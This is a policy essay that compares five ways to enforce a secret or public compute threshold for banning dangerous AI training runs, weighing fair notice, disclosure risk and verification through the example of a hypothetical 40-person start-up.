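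To compare these five designs, suppose a start-up plans a training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the ban begins at 10^24 FLOP. None of its 40 employees has a security clearance. DeepSeek valued the chip time for DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, at $5.6 million. At that rate, the start-up's run would cost about $1.5 million and take two months on 500 chips. The start-up will also spend 3 × 10^23 FLOP running another company's model to generate training data for its own model. If the law counts both amounts, the total is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and the run is illegal.

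### A published limit with classified evidence

Officials first estimate in private how much compute a dangerous system would need. They then set the legal limit well below that estimate and publish the limit, the rules for counting compute, and an outline of their reasons. The estimate and the experiments behind it stay classified.

The start-up can look everything up before it spends any money. If practice material counts, the start-up can halve the amount to bring its total down to 9.5 × 10^23.

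Officials also have to hide the size of the safety margin. If they were known to always set the limit at one-thirtieth of their estimate, anyone could multiply a limit of 10^24 by 30 to recover the estimate. They would have to keep lowering the limit too, because a thirtyfold margin would disappear in about 23 months if efficiency rose sixfold a year.

Some companies already keep a safety margin voluntarily. Google DeepMind (2025) publishes the levels of ability it considers critical and says it applies safeguards before its models reach them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

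The EU's AI Act is the closest existing law, although crossing its threshold of 10^25 FLOP brings extra duties rather than a ban. The European Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Because the delegated act amends a regulation, the EU has to publish it in the Official Journal, as it should have published the list of banned cabin items in Heinrich. The European Parliament and the member governments first get three months to object, and either can extend that to six.

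Under these rules a start-up gets the same notice as Google, but the procedure is slow. At the sixfold annual rate, training would become about 1.6 times more efficient in three months and 2.4 times in six. A ban that used this procedure would need to adopt several future cuts to its threshold at once.

The AI Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. The developer can argue that the model should not be classed as posing systemic risk. The Commission must publish a list of the models it does class that way, while protecting trade secrets.

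*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an American policy paper that names no author or sponsor, proposes publishing several hazard levels for AI instead of one limit. Federal agencies would agree on the levels and the safeguards each one requires. These agencies would include the standards institute NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. The levels are modelled on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs.

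The levels would be public, but intelligence agencies would probably rely on some classified evidence to support them. The paper doesn't say whether a number would mark the start of each level, and none of its levels is a ban. The start-up would need a number and a clear prohibition to know whether its run was legal.

A wide margin outlaws many harmless models, and companies cannot see the evidence that supposedly justifies it. A start-up might suspect that officials set a low limit to protect its larger rivals. California's SB 53 suggests a partial remedy. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities. Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as they safely can, they must describe what kind of material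 they removed and why, and they must keep the full text for five years.

A government could follow the same rule when it publishes its reasons for a compute limit. The start-up would see, for instance, that officials had removed two pages about an experiment on virus design. It could not judge the experiment, but an auditor could later read those pages and check whether they supported the limit.

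SB 53 lets each developer choose both its thresholds and its redactions, which suits a disclosure law better than a ban. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, explains that California trusts companies to design their own safeguards and has public bodies check their claims. The state must still decide, among other things, how much detail the frameworks should contain. A discussion draft of a federal bill, summarised by the Office of Rep. Trahan, would place a similar duty on developers with revenue above $500 million. The start-up would be exempt and could learn about thresholds only from its rivals' frameworks.

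### A public pass mark with secret questions

In this arrangement, the law specifies the dangerous ability, how inspectors measure it, and the score at which a model becomes illegal. Inspectors keep only the test questions secret.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* makes the same division but carries no legal penalty. Gray Swan, which tests AI models for harmful abilities, publishes its methods and results but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. By November 2026 the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of defeating the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

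Those scores measure safeguards, which a developer can improve after training and a thief might remove. To enforce a ban on dangerous ability, inspectors would have to test what a model can do without its safeguards.

If the pass mark is again 60% on a set of virus-design problems, the start-up could spend two months and $1.5 million before learning that its model is illegal.

Inspectors can reduce this risk by testing the copies of the model that developers routinely save during training. If inspectors tested a copy after every 10^23 FLOP, the start-up would get eight scores and could stop training when a score reached 50%. The law would punish a developer only for continuing to train after a copy had reached 60%.

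Frequent testing uses up questions. If 40 companies each submitted eight model copies a year, and inspectors asked 1,000 new questions each time, the inspectors would need 320,000 questions a year. They could reuse many of them if they ran the models on their own computers.

Under a ban, a company could run low-cost tests first and skip the full test if its model stayed below preliminary thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has published a template for developers whose models are still behind the leaders. The template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, starts with low-cost tests and "pre-hazard" thresholds.

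Rival governments would have trouble trusting each other's questions, so each could write half of them and keep its half secret from the other. A model would be illegal if it reached the pass mark on either half, so neither government could protect its own companies by writing impossible questions. Either government could still write very easy questions to outlaw its rival's models. To detect that, they could compare how an older model that anyone can download scores on each half.

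### A classified annex that the statute announces

In the third design, the public statute sets out the ban, the penalties and the metric. It also says that a classified annex contains the limit, and names the people who review it. British judges accepted this kind of signposting for surveillance rules. Cleared legislators check that the limit fits the statute's purpose, and cleared judges hear disputes.

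Executive Order 14409 has a classified threshold without this system of review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It makes two proposals:

- The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, as they do in the federal programme for approving cloud services.
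- NIST would consult the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, and then publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner with early access to new models.

Extra assessors would take time and money, but the Federation of American Scientists expects the cost to be manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. A bigger weakness is that the centres depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA. If the law carried prison sentences, the legislature's auditor could choose the assessors instead.

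The threshold would stay unpublished under both proposals, so the first would help the start-up only if assessors caught a mistake that affected it. A ban could use a version of the second with published criteria for who may read the annex, which would let the start-up find out whether it qualified.

Without access to the annex, the start-up knows only that its run might be illegal. Background checks on its engineers could take longer than the run. It would also be one of many applicants, because far more than six companies can afford a $1.5 million training run. The drafters could instead publish a lower threshold, such as 10^23 FLOP, and require everyone to ask permission before exceeding it. They could then make the annex binding only on companies that have received the annex.

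A criminal trial would make a classified limit harder to keep secret. Since 1980, the Classified Information Procedures Act has let American judges replace classified evidence with a summary, provided the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. A summary could conceal how inspectors detected a training run, but it could hardly conceal the limit, because the jury has to decide whether the company exceeded it. The court could show the limit only to the trial's participants, but these would include twelve jurors, who do not need clearances.

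Supporters of an annex could reply that few cases would reach a jury, because inspectors would refuse to approve a dangerous run before it began. This is reasonable where inspectors control every large data centre, but the most likely defendant is a company that hid its run from them.

### Private rulings before anyone is liable

A regulator can also keep the limit secret and rule on each planned run. A company describes its run, and the regulator approves or refuses it in a letter that binds both sides. Prosecutors can charge a company with exceeding the limit only if it has already received a refusal.

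That rule alone would give companies a reason not to apply, so the law would also have to punish any company that trained above the lower public threshold of 10^23 FLOP without applying.

The start-up would ask whether practice material counts and whether it may train at 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The regulator might approve the run on condition that the practice material used no more than 10^23 FLOP. The start-up would then have exact instructions but would learn only that the limit was at least 9 × 10^23 FLOP. A company could look for the limit by applying for ten runs of different sizes, so the regulator would have to restrict the number of applications or approve runs only in a few standard sizes.

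The closest current proposal is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it a full licensing regime because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. They think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Under a ban on building dangerous systems, the government would have to decide before training starts.

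Waiting for that ruling could be expensive for the start-up, which has to pay its staff and perhaps reserve chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory federal testing before release that would let developers proceed with a release if the testers missed a deadline. It concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the testing agency could keep up.

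Suppose ten officials can each decide one application a month, or 120 a year in total. If companies file 200, 80 will still be waiting at the end of the year. If a missed deadline counted as approval, companies could get dangerous runs through by swamping the regulator with applications. If it counted as refusal, an understaffed regulator would block harmless work. A ban should treat a missed deadline as refusal, because a start-up can recover from a delay more easily than a country can from a dangerous model. The regulator could shorten the queue by automatically approving ordinary runs that used methods on a published list.

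Resident inspectors could also answer questions quickly. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would put teams of federal examiners inside the companies developing the most advanced AI, with full access to their models. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's proposals of November 2026 include independent monitors for AI laboratories. But no government would station a team at a start-up with 40 employees. If examiners gave informal advice, the largest developers could ask them questions every day while the start-up waited for a letter. The regulator would have to put any advice about whether something was legal in writing and publish a version without the company's name, as Congress required for tax rulings.

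### Secrecy with an expiry date

Under the last design, officials keep a new limit secret when they adopt it, but the statute requires them to publish it on a fixed date. Software researchers have a similar custom. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details even if the maker hasn't fixed it.

Project Zero can keep to its deadline because a delay would mostly benefit someone else. Governments find it harder to release their own secrets on time. In 1992 Congress ordered all records on President Kennedy's assassination to be released by October 2017, unless the president certified that some had to remain secret. Presidents Trump and Biden postponed part of the release, and officials were still publishing withheld material in 2025.

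An AI law could discourage officials from delaying publication of a secret limit by including a stricter public limit as a fallback. For example, if officials did not publish a secret limit of 10^24 FLOP by the deadline, a limit of 10^23 FLOP would automatically replace it. The ban would stay in force, and every affected company would have a reason to press officials to publish on time.

Until publication, the start-up is no better off than under an annex. It could wait, but larger rivals with cleared staff could train their models in the meantime. To prevent this, the law would have to offer private rulings during the secret period.

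Keeping a limit secret temporarily achieves little if officials lower it at a steady rate, because outsiders can calculate the current figure from the old one. Temporary secrecy is more useful after an unexpected discovery. Suppose officials learn of a cheap way to train a dangerous model. They could order the laboratories already using it to stop, spend 90 days helping data centres learn to detect it, and then publish the prohibition. If the start-up's application described that method, the regulator could refuse it and explain why in confidence. If the start-up had found the method independently and never heard from the regulator, it would not be liable for using it before the ban became public.

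### How the designs compare

The ratings below are judgements about how well each design would work if competent officials ran it. A good rating for disclosure risk means outsiders would learn little useful information.

| Design | Fair notice | Disclosure risk | Threshold engineering | Equal treatment of firms | Verification by other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published limit, classified evidence | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
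| Public pass mark, secret questions | Fair | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
| Announced classified annex | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Private rulings | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Secrecy until a fixed date | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |

The annex rates only fair on disclosure risk because its readers could leak it and a trial might reveal it. It rates poorly on threshold engineering because the companies best able to exploit the limit are also the most likely to have cleared staff. An annex makes more sense when very few companies are involved and the detail would directly help an attacker, as with the design basis threat for nuclear plants.

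Private rulings are poor for verification because a foreign government cannot tell whether its rival approves larger runs for its own companies. Joint approval by inspectors from both countries, as in the MIRI draft, would improve verification, but it would require telling both governments the limit.

The published limit works only fairly well against threshold engineering. If the start-up had found a way to get five times more from each operation, its run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP would be legal and might still produce a dangerous model. Secret questions could catch that model during training, so a ban could use both a published limit and secret questions.

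Under such a law, the start-up would look up the compute limit, ask for a ruling on its practice material and let inspectors test copies of the model during training. Nobody at the company would need a security clearance. The government would still keep secret the evidence behind the limit, the test questions and, for a short time, any newly discovered method.
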